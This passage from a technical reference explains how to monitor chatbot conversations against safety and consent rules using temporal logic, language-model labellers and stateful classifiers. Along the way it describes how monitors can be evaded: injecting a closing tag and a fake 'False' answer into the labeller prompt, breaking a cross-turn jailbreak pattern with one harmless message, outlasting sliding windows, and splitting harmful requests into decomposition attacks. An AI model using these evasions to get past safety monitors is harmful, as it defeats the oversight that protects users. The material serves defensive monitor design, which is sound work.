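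SpecGuard's patterns cover only Chinese and English. If a user writes in Spanish, few patterns will match, and the trace will look like that of a harmless conversation. An operator should detect the language first and treat a trace from an unsupported language as missing information, not as evidence that no rule was violated.

Unlike patterns, a language model that labels text can be misled by instructions in that text. PL-Guard inserts the user's message unchanged into the labelling prompt, between two tags. A user could type the closing tag and then claim that the correct answer is "False". Chatterji and colleagues did not test this attack. Their labeller can answer only "True" or "False", which limits the damage to a wrong label but does not stop the attacker from getting the label they want.

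The risk that users will mislead the labeller depends on the proposition. Someone who wants to end a scene has no reason to hide it, while a fifteen-year-old who wants a romantic story has a reason to hide their age. It makes sense to check every turn with both a model and simple text patterns that need little compute, because an instruction aimed at the model won't affect the patterns. The service can also detect some propositions without labelling text. For example, a "stop" button gives the monitor an exact event, although the labeller still has to check the text for users who type their request.

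### How accurate language models are as labellers

Alamdari and colleagues measured labelling accuracy for six language models, from Qwen-7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on logs of agents working in three simulated environments. They took the correct labels from programs that read the true state of each environment.

| Environment | Qwen-7B | The other five models |
|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks, a package delivery problem | 0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |
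| TextWorld, a cooking game in text | 0.87 | 0.98–0.99 |
| ScienceWorld, science experiments in text | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

In the delivery problem, larger models were hardly better than the smallest. A likely reason is that the labelling prompt asks about one action at a time, while some of the rules depend on facts an action does not state, such as whether an area of the truck is free. If so, a labeller for conversations would need the earlier turns to interpret messages such as "yes, that's right", which can be a disclosure or an opt-in depending on the question before it.

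These results are encouraging but don't transfer directly to chat. "I'm done" is much more ambiguous than "Open the door to the kitchen", though stronger models have appeared since. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the errors that matter most. If users say stop in one of every 200 turns, a labeller that never detects a stop is still 99.5% accurate. For each proposition, an operator needs to know the labeller's recall (the share of true cases it finds) and its false-positive rate (the share of other turns at which it reports the proposition by mistake).

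### How small errors add up

A latch remembers every mistake that sets it. Suppose the labeller has a false-positive rate of p at each turn, and errors at different turns are independent. The probability that at least one error has set the latch after n turns is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| False-positive rate per turn | 50 turns | 200 turns | 500 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
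| 1% | 39% | 87% | 99% |

For R2, if the labeller wrongly labels an adult as a minor on 0.1% of turns, the service would wrongly treat 39% of adults as minors by the end of a 500-turn session. To keep this below 1%, the labeller could make no more than about one such error in 50,000 turns.

If the labeller misses a disclosure, the latch stays unset and the monitor does not enforce R2 for the rest of the conversation. With a recall of 90%, this happens in one in ten sessions where a user gives their age once. Lowering the labeller's threshold would catch more disclosures but also set more latches by mistake.

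R3 has six latches, one for each detail, and each can be set by mistake. If each detail is wrongly detected on 0.1% of turns, a 500-turn session in which the model reveals nothing would still have a 17% chance of a false alarm. If the model has already revealed three details, which R3 allows, a mistake about any of the other three causes a false alarm, and the chance of one over the next 500 turns is about 78%. Mistakes are less serious for R1 because its bit can change back. A stop detected by mistake interrupts the scene, but the user can opt in again.

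In practice, errors cluster rather than occurring independently. A story with a fifteen-year-old character may cause a dozen false disclosures, while another story causes none. For the same average error rate, clustered false disclosures affect fewer sessions, so the percentages above are probably too high. Clustering also makes repetition less effective at preventing missed disclosures. With three independent chances at 90% recall, only one disclosure in 1,000 would go undetected, but a labeller that misinterprets a user's slang may miss all three.

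Rare events cause a further problem, even with an accurate labeller. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, study agents that use noisy sensors to track their progress through a finite-state machine, much as a monitor does. Let π be the share of turns at which a fact is true, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a detection is correct:

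P(fact | detection) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In their example, a sensor is right 99% of the time both when a coffee machine is present and when it is absent. Only two of the 108 squares on the map have one, so a detection has only a 65% chance of being correct. For R2, suppose users disclose that they are minors in one of every 1,000 turns, and the detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. A detection is then correct 47% of the time, so a monitor that latches on every detection would be wrong slightly more than half the time it latches.

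### Confirming before setting a latch

The simplest remedy is to require more evidence before setting a latch. At a false-positive rate of 1%, waiting for a second detection anywhere in the session reduces the share of 200-turn sessions with a wrong latch only from 87% to 60%, and the monitor then misses the age of any user who states it only once. Requiring detections at two consecutive turns would reduce wrong latches to about 2% of sessions, but it would miss even more real disclosures.

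A better approach is to check the same message again with a different labeller. Suppose a second, slower model reviews each flagged turn, wrongly confirming 5% of the false detections and correctly confirming 95% of the true ones. The share of 200-turn sessions with a false latch then falls to about 10%, while recall falls from 90% to about 86%. The second model runs on few turns, so it adds little computation. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so an operator has to measure the 5% rate on turns that the first labeller has flagged.

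The service can also ask the user. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes a similar method for software whose monitor was switched off for a while to save time. When monitoring resumes, the system quickly checks part of the program's state to narrow down what may have happened in the gap. In a story, asking "Do you want to stop here?" narrows down the possibilities for R1 in the same way. Asking is less reliable for R2, because a user who wants to avoid the rule can lie about their age.

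### Recording that a label is unknown

A labeller can mark a proposition as unknown instead of true or false. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) mentions earlier work that marks missing information on individual propositions, so that a monitor can distinguish "false" from "not observed". A latch such as "once p" is then true if p was true at any turn, and unknown if p was never true but was unknown at least once.

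*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) treats an incomplete trace as the set of all complete traces that match what the monitor observed. The monitor gives a definite verdict only if every trace in the set leads to it. Suppose a user clearly says stop at turn 3, writes an ambiguous "enough" at turn 5 and never opts in again. If the model continues the scene at turn 6, the monitor can report a violation of R1 whatever "enough" meant. But if "enough" was the only possible stop, the verdict is inconclusive.

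Assumptions about the system can resolve some of these cases. If the operator assumes that anyone who has passed an identity check is an adult, the monitor can discard every trace in which that user is a minor. If the labeller then reports that the user has clearly disclosed being a minor, no trace fits both the assumption and the observations. Tian's monitors have a separate "out-of-model" verdict for this. Here it could mean a labelling error, a faulty check or a second person at the keyboard, all of which should be investigated. In general, this kind of monitoring is as hard as model checking, the exhaustive analysis of a system's possible behaviour, but it would take little computation for rules such as R1 or R2, which need only a few bits of state.

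Unknown labels add up too. If the labeller is unsure about the user's age at 2% of turns, "once minor" will be unknown or true in 98% of 200-turn sessions. The operator must therefore decide what the service does while the value is unknown. A cautious choice is to treat an unclear stop as a stop and an unclear opt-in as no opt-in. Being equally cautious with R2 would withhold romantic content from nearly every adult in a long session, so the labeller should use "unknown" sparingly and the service needs a way to resolve unknown values.

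### Keeping a probability instead of a bit

The monitor can also store the probability that a latch should be set. Let pₜ be the probability that the user made a disclosure at turn t, given the labeller's output, and let bₜ be the probability that they have made one by then. If turns are independent:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + (1 − bₜ₋₁)pₜ

With the R2 figures used for Bayes' rule, b rises to only about 2% after 200 turns without a detection. One detection then raises it to 48%, and another to 73%. The service could ask for an age check at 40% and block romantic content at 70%, whereas a single bit would allow only one response.

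This is a small case of runtime verification with state estimation, which Bartocci and Grosu helped develop for gaps in software traces. Their method learns a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a system whose internal state is not directly visible, and uses it to fill in missing events and calculate the probability that a rule has been violated. The extra calculations often took more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events, which was a serious problem for real-time software. The added computation would be negligible for a chat service that handles a few bits every several seconds.

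Getting trustworthy probabilities is harder. PL-Guard takes the language model's scores for the answers "True" and "False" and divides the first by their sum. Chatterji and colleagues note that these scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that the proposition is true nine times in ten. Small errors build up in a running total. If the labeller gives a score of 0.01 to each of 200 harmless turns, b reaches 87%, the same as the share of false latches at a 1% error rate. PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule because many weak rules could otherwise add up to a high total. An operator should calibrate the scores on labelled conversations before adding them up over a session.

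The formula for b also assumes that each turn provides new evidence. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested this assumption with agents that had to judge which squares of a map contained gold. Hard thresholds and independent updating were each sensitive to labelling errors in at least one case, while a method given the correct dependencies between propositions over time was much more robust. In a story, the equivalent mistake would be to count ten mentions of a character's age as ten separate disclosures by the user.

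A probability can also make a monitor look more certain than it is. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that these state-estimation methods do not estimate risk conservatively, so the true risk may be higher than the estimate. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) replaces exact transition probabilities with lower and upper bounds. Its definition keeps the observation probabilities fixed, but an operator can bound those in the same way to account for uncertainty in a labeller's error rates. If the false-positive rate for R2 is between 0.05% and 0.5%, a single detection has a 15% to 64% chance of being correct, which is too wide a range to justify an automatic block.

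### Correcting earlier labels

Sometimes the next message shows that a label was wrong. A user writes "I'm only fifteen" at turn 5, then "That was my character, I'm 34" at turn 6. Under SpecGuard's rule that past labels never change, turn 5 keeps the proposition "minor". Changing the label would make the trace more accurate but cause two problems.

First, if the monitor withholds a reply at turn 5 and someone later deletes the label that triggered the refusal, the log no longer contains the reason for it. Li and colleagues rely on unchanging labels to prove that a live monitor and a later audit reach the same verdict on the same conversation. Second, the user could erase the evidence against them. A real fifteen-year-old whose story is interrupted has an obvious reason to claim that it was only a character speaking.

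The service can avoid both problems by recording the correction as a new event. R2 then becomes:

- always (romantic → ¬(¬adult-confirmed since minor))

After a disclosure, R2 forbids romantic content until the service confirms that the user is an adult. The label at turn 5 remains in the trace. The operator decides what counts as confirmation, but it should be more than the user's word. A new opt-in is enough after a mistaken stop under R1.

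Restarting the monitor is riskier because it can discard earlier facts. Alamdari and colleagues use a version that returns to the original formula after each violation and continues checking, partly because labels can be wrong. If R2 is written as always (minor → always ¬romantic), the restart discards the user's earlier disclosure of their age, so the monitor would miss a second romantic reply unless the user gave their age again. Tian's monitors can start a new evaluation while keeping the history, so a past-time version of R2 would still take the disclosure into account.

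An auditor may still want to relabel old conversations, for example after the operator improves the labeller. The new labels should go in a separate trace, marked with the labeller's version number and kept alongside the original. The original trace shows whether the service acted correctly on the information it had, and the new one gives a better estimate of how often users experienced a violation.

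## Running a temporal-logic monitor turn by turn

Once the labeller has decided which propositions are true for a turn, the monitor updates its verdict. If the service holds replies back, this has to happen before the user sees the reply. Practical monitors carry forward a small amount of state between turns, which can be a few bits, a position in a finite automaton, or a formula that changes as the conversation goes on. Keeping the whole trace and evaluating the formula from turn 1 every time would mean repeating 499 turns of work at turn 500.

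### One bit per subformula

Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu described the simplest method in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002). It works for past-time formulas, because the value of each past operator depends only on the current turn and on values from the turn before:

| Formula | Value at the current turn | Value before turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| previous p | the value of p at the last turn | false |
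| once p | p holds now, or "once p" held at the last turn | false |
| historically p | p holds now, and "historically p" held at the last turn | true |
| p since q | q holds now, or p holds now and "p since q" held at the last turn | false |

At each turn, the program evaluates the formula from its smallest parts to its largest and saves the results for the next turn. It stores at most one bit per subformula, and the work per turn depends on the length of the formula, not the conversation.

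R1 is always (scene → (¬stop since opt-in)). If s is the bit for the "since" part, the update is:

sₜ = opt-inₜ ∨ (¬stopₜ ∧ sₜ₋₁), with s₀ = 0

R1 is broken at any turn where the reply continues the scene and s is 0. Here is a session of eight turns:

| Turn | Propositions | s | R1 at this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {opt-in, scene} | 1 | holds |
| 2 | {scene} | 1 | holds |
| 3 | {scene} | 1 | holds |
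| 4 | {stop} | 0 | holds |
| 5 | {} | 0 | holds |
| 6 | {scene} | 0 | violation |
| 7 | {opt-in} | 1 | holds |
| 8 | {scene} | 1 | holds |

At turn 5 the user asks about something else, so no proposition holds and the bit stays at 0. At turn 6 the reply returns to the story, and the monitor reports a violation without rechecking turn 4.

The verdict on the whole session stays "violated" from turn 6 on, so the monitor stores it in a separate latch and keeps updating the bit s as before. The log can therefore show one violation at turn 6 and a permitted scene at turn 8, which matters to anyone counting violations.

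The corrected version of R1, in which an opt-in counts only if the same turn contains no stop, has an even shorter update: sₜ = ¬stopₜ ∧ (opt-inₜ ∨ sₜ₋₁). It gives the same eight values on this trace. All four rules together take eight bits (six of them for R3) and a timestamp, plus a latch for each verdict.

Cohen and Peled had a language model write both the formula and the monitor program, using a series of prompts that included checks on its own output. The recursion is regular enough that a short conventional program can turn any past-time formula into code, and it will produce the same code each time it is given the same formula.

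### When old messages leave the context window

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session exceeds this limit, the service usually drops or summarises the oldest messages. If turn 4 is among them, the model no longer has the user's instruction to stop, and neither does a second model that judges the same shortened text.

The monitor no longer needs the message from turn 4 after using it to set s to 0, because each later value of s follows from the one before it. The service stores the bit in its own database alongside the session, outside the text that the model reads. At turn 400 the bit is still 0 unless the user has opted in again.

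The service should also store the turn at which the bit last changed and the words that changed it, because a reviewer can't tell from the bit alone why an alarm was raised. The witness can then include "turn 4, 'I want to stop playing'".

Some problems remain when old text disappears. The labeller may need it, because "same as last time, please" is an opt-in only if last time was a scene. A rule that the operator adds at turn 300 has no stored bits, so the service has to run it over the saved trace, or relabel the transcript if the rule needs a new proposition. The model also no longer has the stop in its context, so it may keep continuing the scene turn after turn while the monitor withholds each reply. The service can use the stored bit to add a line to the prompt, such as "The user has stopped the scene and has not opted in again", which would probably prevent most of this.

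### Compiling the rule into an automaton

A finite automaton lists in advance every state the monitor can be in. R1 has three:

| Current state | Propositions at the turn | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| no consent (start) | opt-in | consent |
| no consent | scene, no opt-in | violated |
| no consent | neither | no consent |
| consent | stop, no opt-in, no scene | no consent |
| consent | stop and scene, no opt-in | violated |
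| consent | anything else | consent |
| violated | anything | violated |

In the eight-turn session, the automaton is in "consent" after turns 1 to 3, in "no consent" after turns 4 and 5, and in "violated" from turn 6 on. To distinguish turn 8 from turn 6, the designer can remove the "violated" state, redirect the two transitions that lead to it to "no consent", and attach an alarm to them.

The main attraction is that a program can examine all the states before anyone uses the service. It can find a rule that no conversation could ever break, or show that two wordings of a rule are equivalent. It can also work out what each state means for the future. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use four verdicts:

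- **Permanently satisfied:** the rule holds, and no continuation can break it.
- **Currently satisfied:** the rule would hold if the session ended now, but a continuation could break it.
- **Currently violated:** the rule would fail if the session ended now, but a continuation could still satisfy it.
- **Permanently violated:** the rule fails, and no continuation can repair it.

The verdicts "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" split what this reference has so far called "undecided". They are useful when a user may leave at any moment. R1 is currently satisfied through turn 5 and permanently violated from turn 6. A rule that the service must give a closing recap is currently violated until the recap appears, so if the user closes the window first, the monitor has already recorded the failure.

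Looking ahead can also reveal a violation that checking each rule separately would miss. Suppose the operator requires a recap before the session ends and forbids one after the user says stop. If the user says stop before the recap, neither rule is permanently violated on its own, but the two can no longer both hold. A monitor for the combined formula reports this at once, while the recursion would report nothing yet. The operator caused this conflict and should fix it before launch.

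The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially or worse with the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues note that building the automaton is hardly feasible for complex formulas, which are common in business process monitoring because analysts join many constraints into one large formula. An operator with a few dozen conversation rules can compile each one separately and run the automata side by side. This keeps each automaton small, but the operator loses the ability to detect conflicts between rules.

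### Rewriting the formula as the conversation goes on

The third method, formula progression, builds nothing in advance. Alamdari and colleagues use it in their monitor, TRAC (short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). After each turn, the program replaces the formula with whatever still has to hold from the next turn on:

| Part of the formula | What remains after the turn |
|---|---|
| p | true if p holds at this turn, otherwise false |
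| next φ | φ |
| always φ | what remains of φ, and "always φ" |
| eventually φ | what remains of φ, or "eventually φ" |
| φ until ψ | what remains of ψ, or both what remains of φ and "φ until ψ" |

These operators are about the future, so R1 needs a different form. Let C mean "no scene until an opt-in", where the opt-in may never come. R1 is then C ∧ always (stop → C), meaning that scenes are forbidden at the start and after every stop until the user opts in. It permits exactly the same conversations as the past-time version. Here is the same session:

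| After turn | Propositions | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|
| start | | C ∧ always (stop → C) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | {opt-in, scene}, {scene}, {scene} | always (stop → C) |
| 4 | {stop} | C ∧ always (stop → C) |
| 5 | {} | C ∧ always (stop → C) |
| 6 | {scene} | false |

The separate C is present exactly when the bit s is 0, so the remaining formula holds the same information as the bit.

Once the formula is false, it stays false, so the program needs a new starting point to check turns 7 and 8. The simplest choice is to restart from the original formula. This loses the user's disclosure in the future-time version of R2, but it is harmless for R1, because R1 can be violated only when consent is absent, and the original formula also starts without consent. Turn 7 then restores consent, so turn 8 is correctly permitted.

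The program also has to simplify the formula at each turn. If the user says stop again at turn 5, progression produces C ∧ C ∧ always (stop → C). Unless the program removes the duplicate C, the formula gets longer each time the user repeats the request.

Winkler and colleagues get the four verdicts by progressing the formula twice at each turn, once as if the session ended there and once as if it continued. The first result shows whether the rule holds now. For the second, a solver checks whether any continuation could change the answer. They compared this method with automata in tests that included real event logs from business processes. Progression handled 18% more of the test cases, and running both methods in parallel handled about 30% more, because automaton construction ran out of time on large formulas. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast.

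Progression had a clearer advantage when rules contained numbers. One of the team's examples requires a value to rise at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If the value goes from 0 to 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied. An automaton that treats "the value rose" and "the value is 2" as unrelated facts still reports that it could be. The automaton method therefore needs an additional structure, which is infinite in general, so preparation may never finish. Monitoring rules with arithmetic is undecidable in general, so no method can handle every case.

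Speed rarely matters when choosing a method for a chat service, since labelling the turn takes far longer than running any of them on small rules. The recursion is the natural choice for R1 to R4, which all have a past-time form. An automaton suits a small, fixed rule about the future, especially if a reviewer wants to inspect every state. Progression suits formulas that are very long or that the service uses only once, such as one derived from a single user's request.

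### TRAC against language-model judges

An alternative to all three methods is to have a language model read the log and judge whether the conversation broke a rule. When Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches, these judges detected violations less well than TRAC, which uses a language model only to label events. The judges' reasoning about time also became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart.

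Progression works the same way however many steps separate two related events. In one of the team's examples, a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. When an invoice arrives, progression adds "eventually paid" to the remaining formula, where it stays unchanged until the payment, whether that takes one step or 1,000. Similarly, the bit for R2 has the same value five turns after a disclosure as it has 400 turns after.

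TRAC's test environments were simulated tasks, where labelling is easier than in chat. Its comparison with judges therefore supports dividing the work between a labeller and a monitor, but does not show how often the combination would be right about a chat. The finding about distance transfers to chat more easily because it concerns reasoning about order, which R1 and R2 also need. The size of the effect is probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since the team presented the work in June 2026. A current model might also write a short script to track the events, and that script would be a monitor.

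The monitor also uses less compute than a judge that rereads the whole conversation after every turn. If each turn has 200 tokens (word fragments), the judge reads about 25 million tokens over 500 turns, while a labeller that reads only the current turn and the four before it reads about half a million. Caching reduces the compute needed for rereading, but the judge still has more text to search at every turn.

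TRAC can also work in steps smaller than a turn, because its definitions allow each sentence of a reply to count as a separate output with no new input. A service could then hold back one sentence at a time instead of the whole reply, so the user could watch the reply appear. The labeller would have less text to judge at each step, but it would have more chances to make a mistake because there would be more steps.

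### TemporalGuard and the question of who was first

TRAC's experiments concerned tasks, but two other systems from 2026 monitor the conversation itself. *Temporal Guardrails for LLM Conversations*, by Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled, presents one of them, TemporalGuard. Havelund helped devise the one-bit recursion, and two of his coauthors had tested the translation of English rules into past-time logic. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, TemporalGuard enforces past-time temporal-logic constraints on the conversation so far. R1 and R2 are constraints of this form. TemporalGuard also addresses the problem of connecting the formulas to what the text means.

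The other system is SpecGuard. Li and colleagues write that earlier work had monitored the actions of robots, planners and agents, but never the conversational behaviour of a language model. TemporalGuard's earlier date contradicts this. It was presented at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026, and papers were due on 26 March, according to DMANET's *2nd CfP* (2026), a call for submissions. The idea was also circulating more widely by then. The position paper *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (2026) appeared at a conference on autonomous agents in May. One of TRAC's example rules, from the June paper, requires a customer-service model to greet the customer and give its identification number before saying anything else.

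Li and colleagues also make the narrower claim that theirs is the first formal set of rules for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training over several turns. TemporalGuard's date does not settle this claim, which is about the rules rather than the technique.

The programme of RV 2026, the annual runtime verification conference, lists two papers on the same problem. One is on DejaVuGuard, by the same four researchers as TemporalGuard, and the other is on monitoring conversations with first-order temporal logic. R3 requires first-order logic when its limit of three details applies to each person who comes up.

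### SpecGuard's ten rules

R1 to R4 describe what is permitted. SpecGuard's ten formulas describe what is forbidden, so a match means a violation. Four of them describe a single turn and have the form "eventually B". One example for B is:

- harmful objective ∧ request for execution ∧ substantive content ∧ procedural detail ∧ ¬effective refusal

The first two facts are about the user's message, and the others are about the model's reply. Each of the ten formulas can trigger an alarm only if the model has given some substantive help, so a harmful request alone never triggers one.

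The remaining six formulas connect two neighbouring turns and have the form "eventually (H ∧ next G)". In one of them, H is a harmful objective, and G is a request to continue together with a reply that has substantive content, contains at least one kind of harmful detail and does not effectively refuse.

A formula about one turn compiles to an automaton with two states, "searching" and "violated". A formula about two turns adds a third state, "pending", which means the previous turn satisfied H. If a user states a harmful objective at turn 1 and the model refuses, the automaton moves to "pending". If the user writes "go on anyway" at turn 2 and the model supplies the method, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there. If the user instead restates the objective and the model refuses again, the automaton stays in "pending", and turn 2 becomes the new first half of the pattern.

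If turn 2 is about the weather, however, the automaton returns to "searching", and "go on anyway" at turn 3 no longer matches this formula. An attacker could therefore get past it with one harmless message. To prevent this, SpecGuard uses its two history propositions to track earlier harmful objectives. These propositions, and so the labelling code, hold all memory longer than one turn. The team's correctness proof therefore does not cover how that code determines when an old objective is no longer active.

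R1 would need the same treatment in SpecGuard, because a formula that reaches only one turn ahead cannot connect a stop at turn 4 with a scene at turn 6. Someone would have to add a history proposition for "consent is active" and forbid any scene without it. This would work, but the labeller would then implement the "since", and a reviewer who read only the formulas would not find it.

When SpecGuard's runtime mode withholds a candidate reply, it leaves the saved trace unchanged. This makes sense for the reply, because the user never saw it, but discarding the whole turn would be dangerous for R1. Suppose the user says stop and the candidate reply continues the scene. If the service discards the user's message along with the reply, the bit stays at 1 and the next scene is permitted. The service should save the facts about the user's message whether or not it sends the reply.

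### How well SpecGuard detects attacks

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on three benchmarks with a total of 10,075 dialogues. Two are the Chinese and English versions of SafeDialBench, where a dialogue is positive if the model's replies broke a safety rule. In the third, SafeMTData, every complete attack is positive, even if the model refuses at the end. The team fixed all the rules and settings beforehand and kept them the same throughout.

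The main measure, F1, combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The comparison systems were four open guard models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, F1 | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| Best guard model, F1 | 0.759 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| SpecGuard, recall | 98.4% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
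| SpecGuard, session false-alarm rate | 2.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| SpecGuard with only the four same-turn rules, F1 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Extra attacks found by the cross-turn rules | 25 | 172 | 184 |
| Extra false alarms from the cross-turn rules | 1 | 14 | 5 |

The last three rows are the best evidence that temporal rules help. The labels are identical with and without the six cross-turn rules, so the difference can only come from the formulas. Across the three benchmarks, the monitor detected 381 more positive dialogues with the cross-turn rules and raised 20 more false alarms.

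The temporal operators account for only a small part of SpecGuard's lead over the guard models, though. The four same-turn rules alone provide between 72% and 97% of it, depending on the benchmark. Memory may still be important, because same-turn rules can also use the history propositions. There are several possible explanations for the larger part of the lead.

The team gave the guard models each turn separately, with no history, and counted a dialogue as flagged if any turn was flagged. A guard model that read the whole conversation would have been a stronger baseline. Nikolaou and colleagues ran a similar comparison between their plan checker and one that examines each tool call alone. Their checker caught all seven unsafe plans and the other caught one, but they had deliberately chosen rules that the other couldn't check and said they expected the result.

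The alarm threshold also affects the comparison. The team ran the guard models with their standard settings, at which they rarely raise false alarms but miss most attacks. On English SafeDialBench, ShieldGemma has an F1 of only 0.173. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive dialogue above a random negative one, is 0.901, compared with 0.943 for SpecGuard. ShieldGemma would have had a much higher F1 with a lower threshold, so a large part of the F1 gap is due to settings rather than ability.

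Li and colleagues also list results for SafeDream, a learned detector that does accumulate a safety estimate over the conversation. Its F1 is 0.904 on SafeMTData and 0.901 on SafeDialBench, where SpecGuard averages 0.962. The SafeDream scores come from its own paper, which used a different test procedure, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SpecGuard's advantage over a detector with memory is much smaller.

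The dialogues are also short, averaging 4.9 turns, and the team's breakdown groups together all those with five or more. SpecGuard did slightly better on that group than on dialogues of three or four turns, but a role-play session can run to hundreds. Because "violated" is a permanent state, one false alarm affects the rest of the session, and the chance of having had one grows with each turn. If errors were independent from turn to turn, SpecGuard's rates would imply false alarms in 26% to 68% of harmless 50-turn sessions. The real figure is probably lower, because errors cluster and because the benchmarks' negative dialogues can include attacks that the model resisted, which are harder to distinguish from violations than ordinary chat is.

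In the benchmark, 56% of the dialogues are positive. But in a service where only one session in 1,000 contains an attack, the English results would mean about 110 alarms for every correct one, and the Chinese results about 29. At those rates, an alarm could justify a closer look, but not closing the user's account.

### Checking what a reply rests on

All the monitors so far keep a fixed set of facts. A different kind of rule forbids replies that depend on something since withdrawn in the conversation. Suppose the user of the fiction service agrees to a kidnapping scene because the narrator has promised that nobody will be hurt. If the narrator later withdraws the promise, the agreement has lost its basis, but the single bit for R1 is still 1.

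*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for rules of this kind. Its state is a map of the claims made so far. For each claim, the map records who is committed to it, which other claims it depends on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Only active and resolved claims are in good standing.

A language model reads each message and translates it into one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, undermining a claim or revising it. Ordinary code then updates the map. To check a candidate reply, the program starts from the reply's claim and follows the links to everything it depends on. If every claim along the way is in good standing, the reply is grounded. Otherwise the program flags it for another attempt, a retraction or human review.

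When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the same links in reverse. In one of the team's scenarios, engineers choose a system for editing documents together based on three assumptions, one of them about long-running documents. When that assumption changes, the program has to flag the choice of system but not a separate decision about access control. He and colleagues prove that the reverse search finds exactly the claims that the map records as depending on the withdrawn premise.

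An abandoned claim stays abandoned. If someone asserts it again, it enters the map as a new claim with its own support. Similarly, in R1, a new opt-in after a stop is a new event and does not change the earlier one.

Each check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no language model. The map grows with the conversation, whereas the state for R1 remains a single bit, but the growth is not a practical problem at ordinary lengths. Finding everything that a withdrawn premise affects takes less than a microsecond at 2,000 turns. The model that translates each message is the slow and error-prone part, like the labeller in the other monitors.

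The experiments measured whether the map helps models answer questions, which is only indirect evidence that the verifier catches bad replies. In one benchmark, later facts replace 35–40% of the earlier ones, and the model has to give the current values. With the map, five models' accuracy on single-step questions rose from a range of 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98. On another benchmark, which revises a set of premises seven times, a 7-billion-parameter model with the map scored higher than GPT-4o without it.

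Those results used updates that the benchmarks supply in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted every update from raw text, the verifier still beat a system that searches the conversation for relevant passages. On long open-domain conversations, which are closest to ordinary chat, He and colleagues describe the verifier only as competitive with that system.

The guarantee also depends on matching the reply to a claim in the map before the check runs. A reply with no matching claim counts as ungrounded. This is reasonable for advice or a technical decision, where an unsupported assertion is a warning sign. In fiction, the narrator invents something in almost every reply, so the service would have to limit the check to statements about what the user has agreed to.

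## Classifiers that keep a running risk score

A temporal-logic monitor works only if someone can name the relevant events in advance. This is easy for R1, where the event is a request to stop. It is much harder when the purpose of a conversation changes gradually, or when a user pieces together a harmful procedure by asking many small questions, because no single turn contains the event.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally distinguishes direct harm from decomposition attacks. A conversation contains direct harm if ∃ i ≤ t, ∃ h ∈ H : cᵢ ⊨ h, meaning that some message cᵢ expresses a harmful intent h by itself. A filter can detect this without context. In a decomposition attack, the user splits h into many requests, none of which expresses h by itself. An operator also cannot write one formula for each intent, because nobody can list every harmful intent in H in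 advance.

A *stateful classifier* learns from example conversations and gives each turn a risk score that depends on the turns before it. The fiction service doesn't need one for R1 to R4, because those rules all have clear events. It might use one for a story that slowly turns into a request for working instructions, or for the policy against encouraging dependence. The operator would then have to rely on a score, such as 0.83, without a witness that proves a violation.

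### Three ways to use the history

A classifier can get information about earlier turns in three ways:

| | Reads at each turn | Keeps between turns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | every turn so far | the text | cost grows, and a few suspicious turns get lost among many harmless ones |
| Sliding window | the last few turns | those turns | has no access to anything older |
| Recurrent state | the current turn | a fixed-size list of numbers | old evidence can fade, and nobody can read the numbers |

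An attacker can get past a five-turn window by waiting five turns. Mixing in filler also leaves fewer relevant requests in the window. In the harder decomposition attacks in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, every other request is harmless and unrelated to the goal, so a window of five holds only two or three relevant ones.

A recurrent network avoids a fixed cutoff by updating its state at each turn. A common type, the gated recurrent unit, uses this formula for each number in the state:

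hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a new value that the network computes from the current turn and the old state, and zₜ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.05 at every turn, 0.6% of the original value remains after 100 turns. Training can teach the network to keep the gate near zero during harmless turns but doesn't guarantee it, whereas a latch keeps its value exactly.

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind from the security company Highflame. The detector converts each user message into a list of numbers and uses it to update a state of 2,048 numbers. The final classifier also receives the current message directly, so that earlier messages reflected in the state do not obscure a blatant request. Processing each turn takes 19 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

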